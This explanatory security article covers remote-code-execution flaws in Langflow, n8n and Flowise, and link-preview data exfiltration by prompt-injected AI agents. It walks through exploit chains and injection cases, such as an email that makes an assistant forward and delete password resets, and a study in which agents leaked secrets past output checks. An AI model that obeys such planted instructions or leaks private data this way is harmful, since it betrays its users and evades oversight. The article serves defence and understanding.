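# Remote code execution vulnerabilities in AI workflow platforms and link-preview attacks against AI agents

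## AI workflow platforms, remote code execution and link previews

An AI workflow platform is software that lets users connect language models, data sources and actions into automated sequences, often by drawing them as a diagram. Langflow, n8n and Flowise are examples. A company might use one to sort support emails, copy sales leads into a database, or run an agent, which is a language model that can call tools, read data and act on a user's behalf. These tasks require the platform to log in to other systems, so it holds passwords and access keys for them. It also runs code, including some that its users write.

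Attackers can exploit AI workflow platforms and agents in two ways. In remote code execution (RCE), a flaw in the platform lets an outsider run commands on the server. In a link-preview attack, which doesn't compromise the server, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. The agent then writes a link containing private data, and the messaging app that shows the agent's reply sends the data out when it fetches the link for a preview.

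### One message through a workflow

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build AI Workflows with n8n* describes a calendar assistant. A user types a chat message, such as a request to book lunch with a colleague on Thursday. The message is the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. It goes to an AI Agent node (a node is one box in the diagram), where a language model picks out the title, place and times. The workflow then creates the event in Google Calendar.

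At the agent node, the sequence of steps is no longer fixed in advance. According to n8n's documentation page *AI Agent*, the user connects a chat model and at least one tool, and the agent then decides which tools to call. The model itself only produces text. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a structured request for a tool and pauses, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, and the model uses that result to decide what to do next, which may be another tool call or a reply to the user. So when an agent books the lunch, the model writes the request, and the platform attaches the Google credential and contacts Google.

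n8n keeps that credential, and all the others, in its database in encrypted form. By default the key is not far away. Per n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, the software generates a random key on first launch and saves it in a folder on the same machine, unless the operator supplies one through an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it starts. This master key also protects what n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* calls instance secrets, signing keys among them. A signing key is the secret with which a server signs login tokens, and whoever holds it can forge a login. The encryption therefore helps if a thief gets a copy of the database and nothing else. It helps much less against someone who can read any file on the server, and hardly at all against someone who can run code there, because the running program needs the key and so has it.

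AI workflow platforms are designed to run code. n8n's product page *Build AI agents that work predictably in prod*, for example, offers custom code as a way to get extra control over a workflow. Because attackers can use this built-in ability, security depends on who can reach it and what the code can access once it runs. Langflow's flaws left code-running functions open to people without permission. Some of n8n's flaws concern the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code away from the rest of the system.

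Outside text can enter an AI workflow through the chat box, webhooks, public forms, and the emails, web pages and shared documents that its tools retrieve. A webhook is a web address where a workflow receives data. It often has to be reachable from the open internet because the sender is another company's service, and public forms are similarly exposed. Ordinary program code processes an incoming request before any model does, and a mistake in that code can be enough for an attacker to take over the system. The text in the request may later reach a model, which has a different weakness.

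The damage an attacker can do by taking over one server depends on what its users have connected to it. SiliconANGLE's *Cyera researchers detail critical ‘Ni8mare’ vulnerability allowing full takeover of n8n instances* (2026) quotes researchers at the data security company Cyera, who imagine a firm of more than 10,000 employees with a single n8n server that anyone uses, which they call "a single point of failure and a goldmine for threat actors". This is a security vendor's illustration, not a survey of real installations, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The platform's usefulness and its danger both grow roughly in proportion to the number of systems it can log in to.

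### The vocabulary of the attacks

Remote code execution lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. For example, the n8n flaw that Cyera described in January 2026 let an attacker without an account read files on the server and then use that access to run system commands. The attacker's code generally runs with the same permissions as the platform's own process.

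In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that asks someone's AI assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. The attacker only has to send the email and doesn't need to break into the mailbox.

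This works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched content all reach the model as one run of text. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), applications combine them without a reliable way to preserve the boundary between instructions and data. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same root cause. Databases can reliably prevent SQL injection by using queries that pass data separately from commands. Language models had no equivalent when Willison wrote in mid-2025, and he was scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. Lan and colleagues call the agent a "confused deputy", an older term from computer security, because a party with less authority manipulates the agent into misusing its legitimate authority.

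Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) summarised a case, found by the security company PromptArmor, in which an attacker could get Slack's assistant to show the user a link. Clicking the link sent private data to the attacker's server in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The link didn't need to lead to a real page, because a web server receives the path and query string of every address requested from it, and its owner can read the log.

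A link preview is the title, text and image an app shows for a link after fetching the page automatically, which programmers also call unfurling. When someone pastes a link to a news article into Slack or Discord, the app requests the page and shows the headline and picture a moment later. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* that when the link comes from a chatbot with access to private data, unfurling it sends whatever the address contains to the site's server.

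A zero-click attack needs no click on a link or other mistake by the victim. In the Slack AI attack, the victim had to click a link. With link previews on, data can leave as soon as the agent's message arrives, according to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates the case, because the attack may still depend on ordinary use of the product. For example, someone may have to ask for a summary of the inbox before the agent reads the attacker's email.

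### How to read a CVE entry, a CVSS score and a KEV listing

A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability; the n8n flaw above is CVE-2026-21858. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require a record to contain at least one affected product, the type of flaw, a prose description and a public reference. The record should also list fixed versions, but issuers are supposed to assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists. Many issuers supply the affected software themselves.

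Counting CVEs is a poor way to compare products. Flaws that a developer could fix independently get separate CVEs, so an exploit chain (a sequence of flaws in which each provides what the next one needs) can carry several. Two conditions that cause harm only in combination share one CVE. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw may get a new CVE or keep the old one. Issuers can also mark a CVE record as disputed or reject it after publication.

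Under the CVE rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented, non-default changes by an authorised user should not. That distinction is open to dispute on a platform built to run code. When products become vulnerable through the way they use another product's function, each vulnerable implementation gets its own CVE, provided the function can be used securely. Apps that post to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages. On a plain reading, then, a link-preview leak in Slack would be a flaw in the agent's software and not in Slack, though no one might file a CVE for it.

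A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The inputs include whether an attacker can come in over the network, whether they need an account or a victim's help, and what harm they can do. In current versions, 9.0 and above is critical and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. The US standards agency NIST publishes many of these scores in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so a flaw in n8n gets the same score whether the server has one test login or access to a payments system.

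A vulnerability can score 10.0 because the public knows almost nothing about it. When a supplier withholds details, NIST's analysts assume the worst case, so a vulnerability published with no details gets the maximum score. The n8n flaw also scored 10.0, but Cyera had explained how it worked, so the score alone doesn't show how much is known about a flaw. The score may also come from an interested party. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse them all. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised certain categories, and it no longer routinely adds its own score where the issuer has supplied one.

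The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the KEV catalogue, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, including those against a honeypot, a decoy server that exists to attract attacks. It doesn't count scanning or published demonstration code. A listing therefore establishes that an attacker tried to exploit the vulnerability, but not how many servers were compromised, if any.

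Absence from the catalogue is harder to interpret, because it may mean that there were no attacks, that nobody reported them, or that there is no CVE to list. Link-preview leaks may also be absent because CISA defines exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Read strictly, this definition excludes a leak in which every program works normally and no malicious code runs.

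US policy now relies less on severity scores. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to rank patches by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS for this ranking. For the highest-risk combinations, agencies must patch within three days and look for signs of earlier intrusion, since a patch rarely removes an attacker who already has access. An internet-facing workflow server with an automatable RCE flaw listed in the KEV catalogue is high risk on all four factors.

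### The lethal trifecta

Those records describe flaws in individual products, but an agent can leak data even when no single product has an obvious flaw. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is more useful for that case. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

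A link preview supplies the external communication, and it is easy to overlook. An agent that can read a mailbox, but has no browsing tool and no permission to send email, can still send data to a stranger by writing a link in an app that fetches links automatically. Willison, who had been collecting exfiltration cases since 2023, remarked in August 2024 that he hadn't thought about this one before.

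Link previews can also deliver an attack to an agent. Many assistants fetch a web address and feed the page's title and description to the model, and Lan and colleagues tested hidden instructions in those fields. In 480 runs with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, the agent sent out sensitive data about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The results show that a preview can be the untrusted content in Willison's scheme. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because the secret was in plain view in the model's context and the agent read page text without any cleaning, so the 89% is not an estimate for commercial products. The data also left through the agent's own web-request tool rather than a messaging app, so this was not a link-preview attack in the sense above.

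(Lan and colleagues call this "implicit" prompt injection and keep "indirect" for content that the user asked for. The wider definition of indirect prompt injection covers both.)

### Control of a server, or data an agent can read

Remote code execution on a workflow platform and a link-preview attack both begin when outside input triggers an automatic step. A webhook handler parses any data it receives, and a chat app fetches any link that appears in a message, without a person approving either step. Users want this automation from both products.

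The two kinds of attack give the attacker very different things. Someone who can run code on a workflow server may be able to read the credential database, find the key, forge an administrator's login, alter workflows and return later. A link-preview attack yields only text that the agent could read at that moment, and only as much as fits into a web address. It doesn't give the attacker access to any machine. The difference is smaller if the text is a credential. In the Slack AI demonstration, the private data was an API key, which is in effect a password for programs.

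The two kinds of attack also differ in the model's role. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on a bug-bounty platform for AI software. They judged 116 to be related to language models, and only 41 of those required a model to do something for the exploit to work. The other 75 were mostly conventional weaknesses in AI products. The n8n flaw of January 2026 is also conventional. It is a mistake in handling web requests, and it could be exploited on a server that had never run a model. A link-preview attack on an agent needs a model, because the model has to write the link. Some RCE attacks also depend on a model. In 20 of the 41 cases, the software executed code or expressions that a model had generated, so an injected instruction could lead to RCE.

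The two kinds of flaw also need different repairs. An exploit for a parsing bug tends to work every time until the operator installs the patch. An injected instruction works only some of the time, but no patch has yet removed a model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, so vendors have usually blocked the route by which data leaves instead, as Willison observes. A single installation can need both repairs. If an n8n agent answers questions in Slack, updating n8n may fix the webhook code but leave the link previews unchanged.

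## Code-running functions open to people without permission

Langflow deliberately lets people with an account run Python code on its server. Each visual component of a workflow is built on Python code that the user can edit. Naveen Sunkavally (2025), of the security testing company Horizon3.ai, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Sunkavally was sceptical of four critical CVEs that others had filed against Langflow in 2024, because they seemed to assume that the operator had switched login off or that the attacker already had a password. Account holders who run code aren't breaking in, because Langflow already allows them to do so.

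The flaws in this class let someone without permission use a function that runs code. They differ from a sandbox escape, where someone is allowed to run restricted code and finds a way around the restriction.

Who should be able to run code is partly for the maker and the operator to decide, and Langflow's rules have changed. In 2025 every regular user could run code by design, and Sunkavally couldn't see why the software distinguished regular users from superusers (accounts with full administrative rights). By August 2026 an operator could forbid custom code or reserve it for administrators. IBM handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, and its *Security Bulletin* on the administrators-only setting describes a flaw that let regular users bypass it. The part of Langflow meant for custom components correctly blocked them, but the part that builds workflows accepted the same code inside a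 workflow definition without checking the setting. The defence that running code is a feature fails here, because the operator had explicitly withdrawn permission.

### A validation function that ran the code it checked

Langflow has a function that checks a user's Python for mistakes. It sits at an endpoint, a web address where a server accepts one kind of request. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could send code there without logging in, and the server would run part of it. This is CVE-2025-3248. As Sunkavally explains it, the endpoint worked in three steps:

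1. It parsed the submitted text and picked out the import statements, which load other Python modules, and the function definitions.
2. It tried each import. An attacker could exploit this only by first getting a file of their own onto the server, and Sunkavally found no way to do that.
3. It compiled each function definition and then executed it.

Executing a function definition is normally harmless. It makes the function available, but the instructions inside don't run until something calls the function, so a programmer could easily conclude that the check was safe.

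Python, however, evaluates some parts of a function definition immediately, including decorators and default arguments. A decorator is an expression written above a function that usually wraps it in extra behaviour, such as requiring a login. A default argument is the value a function uses when the caller leaves one out. Both can contain almost any expression, including one that starts a system command. An attacker could put a command in either place, and the server would run it while checking the code, without calling the function.

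Sunkavally noticed the suspicious endpoint within minutes of opening the source code, but exploiting it took more thought. He first tried to overwrite existing functions, which failed, and then tried decorators. After the CVE came out, another researcher published a version of the exploit that uses default arguments. Sunkavally also found that an attacker could get a command's output back by putting it in an error message. On a server with login switched on, this could reveal the superuser's name and password.

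Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The CVE was published on 7 April and a public exploit appeared on 9 April, so an operator who relied on CVE announcements had two days to update. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 5 May, according to Intruder's vulnerability-tracking page *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

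Version 1.3.0 required a login to use the endpoint but still executed the submitted definitions. Sunkavally pointed out that a regular user could exploit the endpoint to become a superuser, but that regular users already had other ways to do so.

### Automatic login as a source of accounts

In July 2026 IBM gave the remaining behaviour its own CVE. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-8481 reports that any logged-in user could still make the same endpoint execute decorators and default arguments in versions up to 1.10.0. Since version 1.10.1, the endpoint only compiles the code, which checks whether Python can parse it without running it. The same change in March 2025 would have stopped both outsiders and account holders from running code through the endpoint.

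A login requirement protects a server only if outsiders can't easily get an account. Langflow has an automatic login setting, on by default, so that developers don't have to type a password on their own machines. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-9103, the endpoint behind this setting issued a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach it over the network.

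IBM also describes a problem with Langflow's rules on cross-origin requests, which determine whether a script on one website may use a visitor's browser to contact another server and read the reply. Langflow's defaults allowed any website to do this, so a malicious page could steal a token from a Langflow server that its visitor's browser could reach. In principle, this exposes even a server inside an office network if the visitor's browser is on that network.

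Three CVEs (8481, 9103 and 9198) cover two mistakes, and CVE-2026-9198 combines them. An attacker gets a superuser token from the automatic login endpoint, then uses it to send code to the validation endpoint. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on this exploit chain lists default installations of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. The 2025 fix had only added a login requirement, so the validation endpoint on those servers was in effect open again.

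Automatic login probably also explains an apparent conflict between two records of CVE-2026-0768. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to makers, published the flaw in January 2026, before a fix was available. Its *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) places the flaw in the same validation endpoint and rates it as needing no login. The attacker's code runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-0768* (2026) lists the affected version as Langflow 1.4.2, which came after the 1.3.0 login fix. The two records are consistent if the tested server had automatic login on. Attackers were exploiting this flaw too by 1 September 2026, according to Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026).

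### Why the flaw that needs an account scored higher

IBM scored CVE-2026-8481 higher than CVE-2026-9198 (9.9 versus 9.8), even though only CVE-2026-8481 requires an attacker to have an account. The CVSS vectors, the strings of abbreviated values from which the scores are computed, explain the difference.

The two vectors match on six of their eight values. In both, the attacker comes in over the network (AV:N), the attack is simple (AC:L), no other user has to take part (UI:N), and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high (C:H, I:H, A:H). They differ on privileges and scope. CVE-2026-9198 requires no privileges (PR:N) and has an unchanged scope (S:U), while CVE-2026-8481 requires the low privileges of an ordinary account (PR:L) and has a changed scope (S:C).

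Scope is changed if the harm reaches something controlled separately from the flawed software, as when a flaw in a guest system lets an attacker take over the host machine. Otherwise, it is unchanged. A changed scope raises the score in three ways under the CVSS 3.1 formula.

The formula first calculates exploitability by multiplying 8.22 by four numbers, for network access, complexity, privileges and the victim's help, in that order. For CVE-2026-9198, this gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the privileges number normally drops from 0.85 to 0.62, but it drops only to 0.68 if the scope has also changed. Both conditions apply to CVE-2026-8481, so its exploitability is 3.11 instead of 2.84.

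When all three kinds of harm are high, the impact value is 5.87 if scope is unchanged and 6.05 if it is changed. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) gives the rounded values for that flaw, 6 for impact and 3.1 for exploitability.

Finally, the formula adds the two numbers, caps the result at 10, and rounds up to the next tenth. For CVE-2026-9198, 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the scope is changed, the formula first multiplies the sum by 1.08. For CVE-2026-8481, 6.05 + 3.11 = 9.16, and 9.16 × 1.08 = 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9.

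With the other six values held fixed, the possible scores are:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No account needed | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary account needed | 8.8 | 9.9 |

CVE-2026-9198, the flaw that needs no account, scores higher in either column, by a full point in one and a tenth of a point in the other. IBM's scores reverse that order only because IBM treated the scope differently for each flaw. IBM's bulletins don't explain the difference, and it is hard to see why IBM made it, since both attacks reach the same endpoint, which runs the same kind of code with the same server privileges.

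IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 24 August 2026 also gives different scores to two similar flaws, both of which let logged-in Langflow users run code on the server. CVE-2026-18729 has an unchanged scope and scores 8.8 ("high"), while CVE-2026-19295 has a changed scope and scores 9.9 ("critical"). The difference comes from a judgement about where Langflow's responsibility ends. The PR value, which shows whether someone can carry out the attack without logging in, would be more useful to an operator deciding what to patch first.

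### Public workflows that accepted a stranger's code

Some Langflow endpoints are public by design. A user can mark a flow (Langflow's term for a workflow) as public, for example to put a chatbot on a website. Visitors can then run the flow without logging in.

CVE-2026-33017, which the project disclosed in March 2026, was a mistake in the endpoint that builds these public flows. A visitor's request could include an optional field containing a complete flow definition. If it did, Langflow used the visitor's definition instead of the owner's definition in its database, and ran any Python code in the visitor's components without a sandbox.

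The attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which often appears in the link its owner shares. The project's advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), says automatic login removed this requirement, because an attacker could take a superuser token and create a public flow. The malicious code ran while Langflow was assembling the flow, before the flow started. The advisory reports that all six test runs on version 1.7.3 succeeded.

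Adding a login had been enough to shut strangers out of the validation endpoint in 2025, at least on servers without automatic login. It couldn't work here, because a public chatbot that asks visitors for an account is no longer public. The advisory instead recommends removing the optional field, so that visitors can supply messages but never a workflow. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists versions before 1.9.0 as affected. (The flaw's score of 9.3 comes from CVSS 4.0, which has no scope value and rates harm to other systems separately. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 9.8s and 9.9s above.)

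Even without that field, a public flow can be dangerous if its owner has added a component that runs code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes one such component, a tool made from a user's Python code, which Langflow executed while building the flow. Once a legitimate user had published a flow containing this tool, any visitor could exploit it.

Langflow had a guard function meant to keep code execution out of public flows, but it relied on an incomplete denylist, a list of components to block. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists several missing agent components that can execute code, including one for CSV files. IBM scored this flaw lower, at 8.1, because it judged the attack to be more complex. A denylist is awkward here because developers must remember to add every new component that can run code, and any they forget remains usable in public flows.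 If the guard used a list of permitted components instead, forgetting one would only make a harmless component unavailable.

Langflow supports Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents call one another over a network. In August 2026 IBM reported that Langflow's A2A endpoint ran public agent flows without the check that other public endpoints applied, so a stranger could execute Python on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-19286, applied only if the operator had enabled A2A and someone had published an agent flow that required no authentication. IBM scored it 9.8 and fixed it in version 1.11.2.

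The project had now fixed the same weakness at several endpoints, one at a time. Langflow has many ways to start a workflow, and each can reach the same few lines of code that execute Python. If the developers put the check where a workflow starts, they have to repeat it for every way of starting one, including any they add later. A check next to the shared code would cover all of them, but it would need reliable information about who started the workflow and what the operator has allowed.

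### The October 2026 bulletin

IBM's next set of critical Langflow flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. Langflow can offer its flows as MCP tools, so another company's agent could, for example, use one to look up an order. An MCP client usually starts by requesting a list of the server's tools.

On 28 October 2026 IBM published two flaws that each scored 9.8 and that attackers can exploit without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. IBM gave few details. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one flaw as code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration" (the listing of tools). IBM described another as an incomplete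 fix to a control on automatic login. The same bulletin includes a flaw that lets a low-privileged user make Langflow's built-in Agentic Assistant write harmful code.

*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an exploit chain that starts at Langflow's automatic login endpoint. According to Trent, the endpoint still returned a superuser session because earlier repairs had shortened the life of the tokens without stopping Langflow from giving them to strangers. An attacker could use that session to reach Langflow's MCP endpoints, find the tools for creating and running flows, and use them to build a flow that contains Python code. This is plausible for a server with automatic login on, but IBM rated CVE-2026-110186 by itself as needing no account, and it hasn't confirmed that an attacker needs both flaws.

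A public module in Metasploit, a widely used collection of security testing tools, connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools. The Hacker News reports that the module doesn't run any code on the server, and that its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on. The test shows an authentication bypass under that setting, but neither it nor IBM's bulletin establishes whether a server with automatic login off is safe.

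Langflow's MCP code had already mishandled the no-authentication case. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on an earlier group of flaws describes a function that determined which MCP connections needed an access key. It had no rule for the default authentication setting, "none". With a feature called MCP Composer enabled, Langflow therefore treated some callers without credentials as the system superuser, although callers without an identity should have very few rights. IBM called that flaw an incomplete fix as well.

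Every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 has the two October flaws, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.13.0 fixes both and turns automatic login off by default. The project released 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, 22 October, but 1.12.8 lacks the fixes, so an operator who updated to it would have remained vulnerable.

Version 1.13.0 also has a known authorisation flaw, which IBM disclosed on 3 December. It lets a logged-in attacker read or alter data they shouldn't have access to. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists 1.13.0 among the affected versions and recommends 1.13.1 or later.

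### A Flowise settings field that ran as code

Langflow's validation endpoint was built to receive code, but in Flowise, a similar platform written in JavaScript, the flaw CVE-2025-59528 was in a place where users entered settings. Flowise's CustomMCP node connects a workflow to an external MCP server using a configuration that the user types in. This text is meant to be JSON, a format that holds data and no instructions.

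According to Flowise's September 2025 advisory, version 3.0.5 converted this configuration text into data by passing it to JavaScript's Function constructor, which treats text as code. An ordinary configuration produced the expected settings, but Flowise also ran any instructions in the text with the full rights of its own process, so they could read files and start other programs. The flaw had a severity score of 10.0, and version 3.0.6 fixed it.

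Programmers sometimes take this shortcut because it tolerates small errors that a strict JSON parser rejects, such as a missing pair of quotation marks. But it also means that anyone with permission to edit the settings can run code. An operator might give that permission to far more people than they would trust with a command line, and the settings form shows no warning. This is harder to defend as a feature than Langflow's editable components, where users can see that they are writing a program.

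### Operators, makers and unsafe defaults

One response to all these cases is that operators shouldn't put such tools on the internet. Sunkavally urged caution with any recently developed AI tool, and advised operators who must expose one to put it in an isolated private network or behind the company's single sign-on. When he wrote in April 2025, the internet-scanning company Censys could see more than 500 exposed Langflow servers. A platform that runs its users' code is in some ways a remote command line, and few administrators would leave one open on the web. Operators who checked Langflow's source code could also have found a description saying that automatic login "should only be used in development environments".

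The same warning is also the best evidence against the maker, because it shows that Langflow's developers knew the setting was unsafe outside development and still left it on by default, up to and including version 1.12.8. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default counts as a vulnerability in the product, so the formal position favours the operators here. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German account of the October flaws, treats automatic login as an amplifier of the other problems.

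Trent describes the same problem in MCP servers generally. He writes that many start without authentication and accept connections from the whole network, when they could accept them only from programs on the same machine. The protocol doesn't enforce authentication, so each maker has to add it. He gives no figures, so his account doesn't establish how common this is.

A safer default would have helped in some of the Langflow cases and made no difference in others:

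| Flaw | How an outsider could run code | Would turning automatic login off have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The validation endpoint had no login check | No |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login supplied a superuser token for the validation endpoint | Yes |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The public-flow endpoint accepted a stranger's workflow | Only if the server had no public flow |
| CVE-2026-19286 | The public A2A endpoint skipped a check | No |
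| CVE-2026-110186 | Through MCP tool listing | IBM hasn't said |

Sunkavally believed in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet already had login enabled. If he was right, many of the operators vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248 had already followed the obvious advice to enable it. Login protection can also fail for other reasons. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a separate flaw that let strangers read the signing key.

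Keeping the server off the internet would have stopped direct attacks from outside in every case in the table, so it is good advice. But operators who exposed a server aren't necessarily to blame. Public flows and A2A endpoints are meant for outsiders to use, and a vendor that offers a public chatbot feature should expect people to publish chatbots. Isolation also gives little protection against a colleague with an ordinary account, or against a malicious web page that steals a token through an employee's browser.

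The developer is mostly responsible for the flaws in public endpoints. Responsibility for automatic login is less clear, because the operator could have switched it off. But the developer can change the default once for everyone; otherwise each operator has to override it, and some will never hear of the setting.

Changing the default can disrupt existing installations. The Hacker News advises operators who have relied on automatic login to set up their existing account for password sign-in before they upgrade to 1.13.0. Those who skip this step may be locked out, and deleting and reinstalling Langflow to get back in can permanently erase their flows. The number of users facing this problem grew while the unsafe setting was the default. Langflow changed the default almost nineteen months after the release that made login the only barrier in front of the validation endpoint.

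## File reads and sandbox escapes that lead to control of a server

A single mistake in Langflow's validation endpoint let outsiders run code. An exploit chain achieves the same result by using several flaws in sequence. A chain against n8n can start with a flaw that lets an outsider read the server's files and end with an escape from the sandbox that restricts the code account holders write in their workflows. Reading files doesn't let the outsider run code, and the escape requires getting code into a workflow first, but together the two flaws can let someone without an account take over the server.

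### A form that accepted a file's location as an upload

CVE-2026-21858, which Cyera named "Ni8mare", starts with the web forms that n8n users build to collect material from other people, such as CVs from job applicants. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) traces the flaw to the way n8n determined how to read an incoming request.

A web request that carries data normally has a Content-Type header, a label giving the data's format. When a browser uploads a file, it labels the request "multipart/form-data". n8n passed requests with this label to the Formidable library, which saves each file under a random name in a temporary folder. n8n then recorded each file's location in an object named req.body.files. If the label was anything else, n8n used its ordinary parser, which filled req.body with whatever the sender had written.

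Because req.body.files is part of req.body, a sender who declared a different content type could write the upload records by hand. n8n's chat trigger checked the content type before looking for files, but its form handler didn't. An attacker could therefore submit a form declared as JSON, with a fake upload record containing the path of any file on the server. The form handler would copy that file into n8n's storage as if someone had uploaded it, then pass it to the next step of the workflow.

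Two existing protections did not stop the attack. Formidable's random names stop an uploader from choosing where a file goes, but the attacker's request never reached Formidable. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) reports that n8n has also had a rule since version 1.2.1 that keeps workflows from reading or writing the folder with n8n's own settings. Attias read files in that folder on a much later version, so the form handler evidently copied files without applying the rule. The security company Miggo analysed the patch and found that n8n had added the missing check on the label to its upload-handling functions.

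### From a copied file to an administrator's login

Attias demonstrated the rest of the attack on a fictional company's knowledge base. Employees add documents to it through a form, and a chat assistant answers questions about them. He used the flaw to load a standard Linux file that lists the machine's accounts, then asked the assistant what it contained. The language model had access to the company's uploads, which now included the server file, so the model wasn't at fault.

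Attias needed two more files to forge a login. n8n identifies a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request. The cookie holds the user's ID and the first ten characters of a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that n8n computes from the user's email address and stored password. n8n signs the cookie with a secret key that differs between installations. In a Docker installation, the user records are in a database file and the key is in a configuration file in the same folder. Attias loaded both files and asked the assistant for the administrator's details and the key, which were enough to compute a valid cookie. He didn't have to work out the password, because n8n stores it in hashed form and uses that form to compute the fingerprint.

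Logged in as the administrator, he created a workflow with an Execute Command node, which runs system commands. Only the first step exploited a bug, the missing check, which exposed the files that gave an attacker access to the signed cookie and the command node. Both of those worked as n8n had designed them.

| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Submit a false upload record | n8n 1.65.0 to 1.120.4, with an active form that the attacker can open |
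| Get the file's contents back | A workflow that returns the file or reveals what is in it |
| Forge the administrator's login | The user records and the key, both in files that n8n can read |
| Run commands | The Execute Command node or a sandbox escape |

The condition in the second row is the hardest to meet. The third cannot be met, at least in this form, if the operator keeps the database on another machine. The fourth was easy to meet on any vulnerable server, because n8n enabled the Execute Command node by default until version 2.0.

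Langflow's CVE-2026-33497, which let strangers read the signing key, involves a path traversal. The attacker asks for a file in a permitted folder but adds steps to the file's name that lead up and out of that folder. In Ni8mare, the attacker states the file's location directly. Both flaws let an outsider choose which file the server opens, and both servers kept the key in a file that their web-facing process could read.

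The attack on Langflow takes fewer steps. An attacker without an account could read the key without relying on someone's workflow to return it. To forge a login, the attacker presumably still has to name a real account, but it doesn't have to be an administrator's if the server lets every user run Python.

### What the score of 10.0 assumes

Rapid7's analysis suggests that Ni8mare is less severe than its score of 10.0 indicates. To be exploitable, a server must have a custom form that handles uploads without checking the content type, and reading files leads to code execution only "in some cases".

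Rapid7's description of the form was slightly too narrow. n8n also believed at first that the form needed an upload field, but it later corrected its *Security Advisory* to say that forms without one were vulnerable too. King (2026) had already reported in *The Ni8mare Test*, which Horizon3.ai published the day after the disclosure, that any form would work.

Finally, the attacker needs a way to get the file back. n8n (2026) told operators that they were affected only if a workflow had both a form trigger and a Form Ending node that returns a file. Those conditions cover the most direct route, in which the form itself sends the file to the visitor, but not Attias's knowledge base, where a chat assistant returned the contents. An operator who relied on them could have wrongly concluded that a server was safe. King mentions another possible route, n8n's log of past workflow runs, but only a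 logged-in user can download a file from there.

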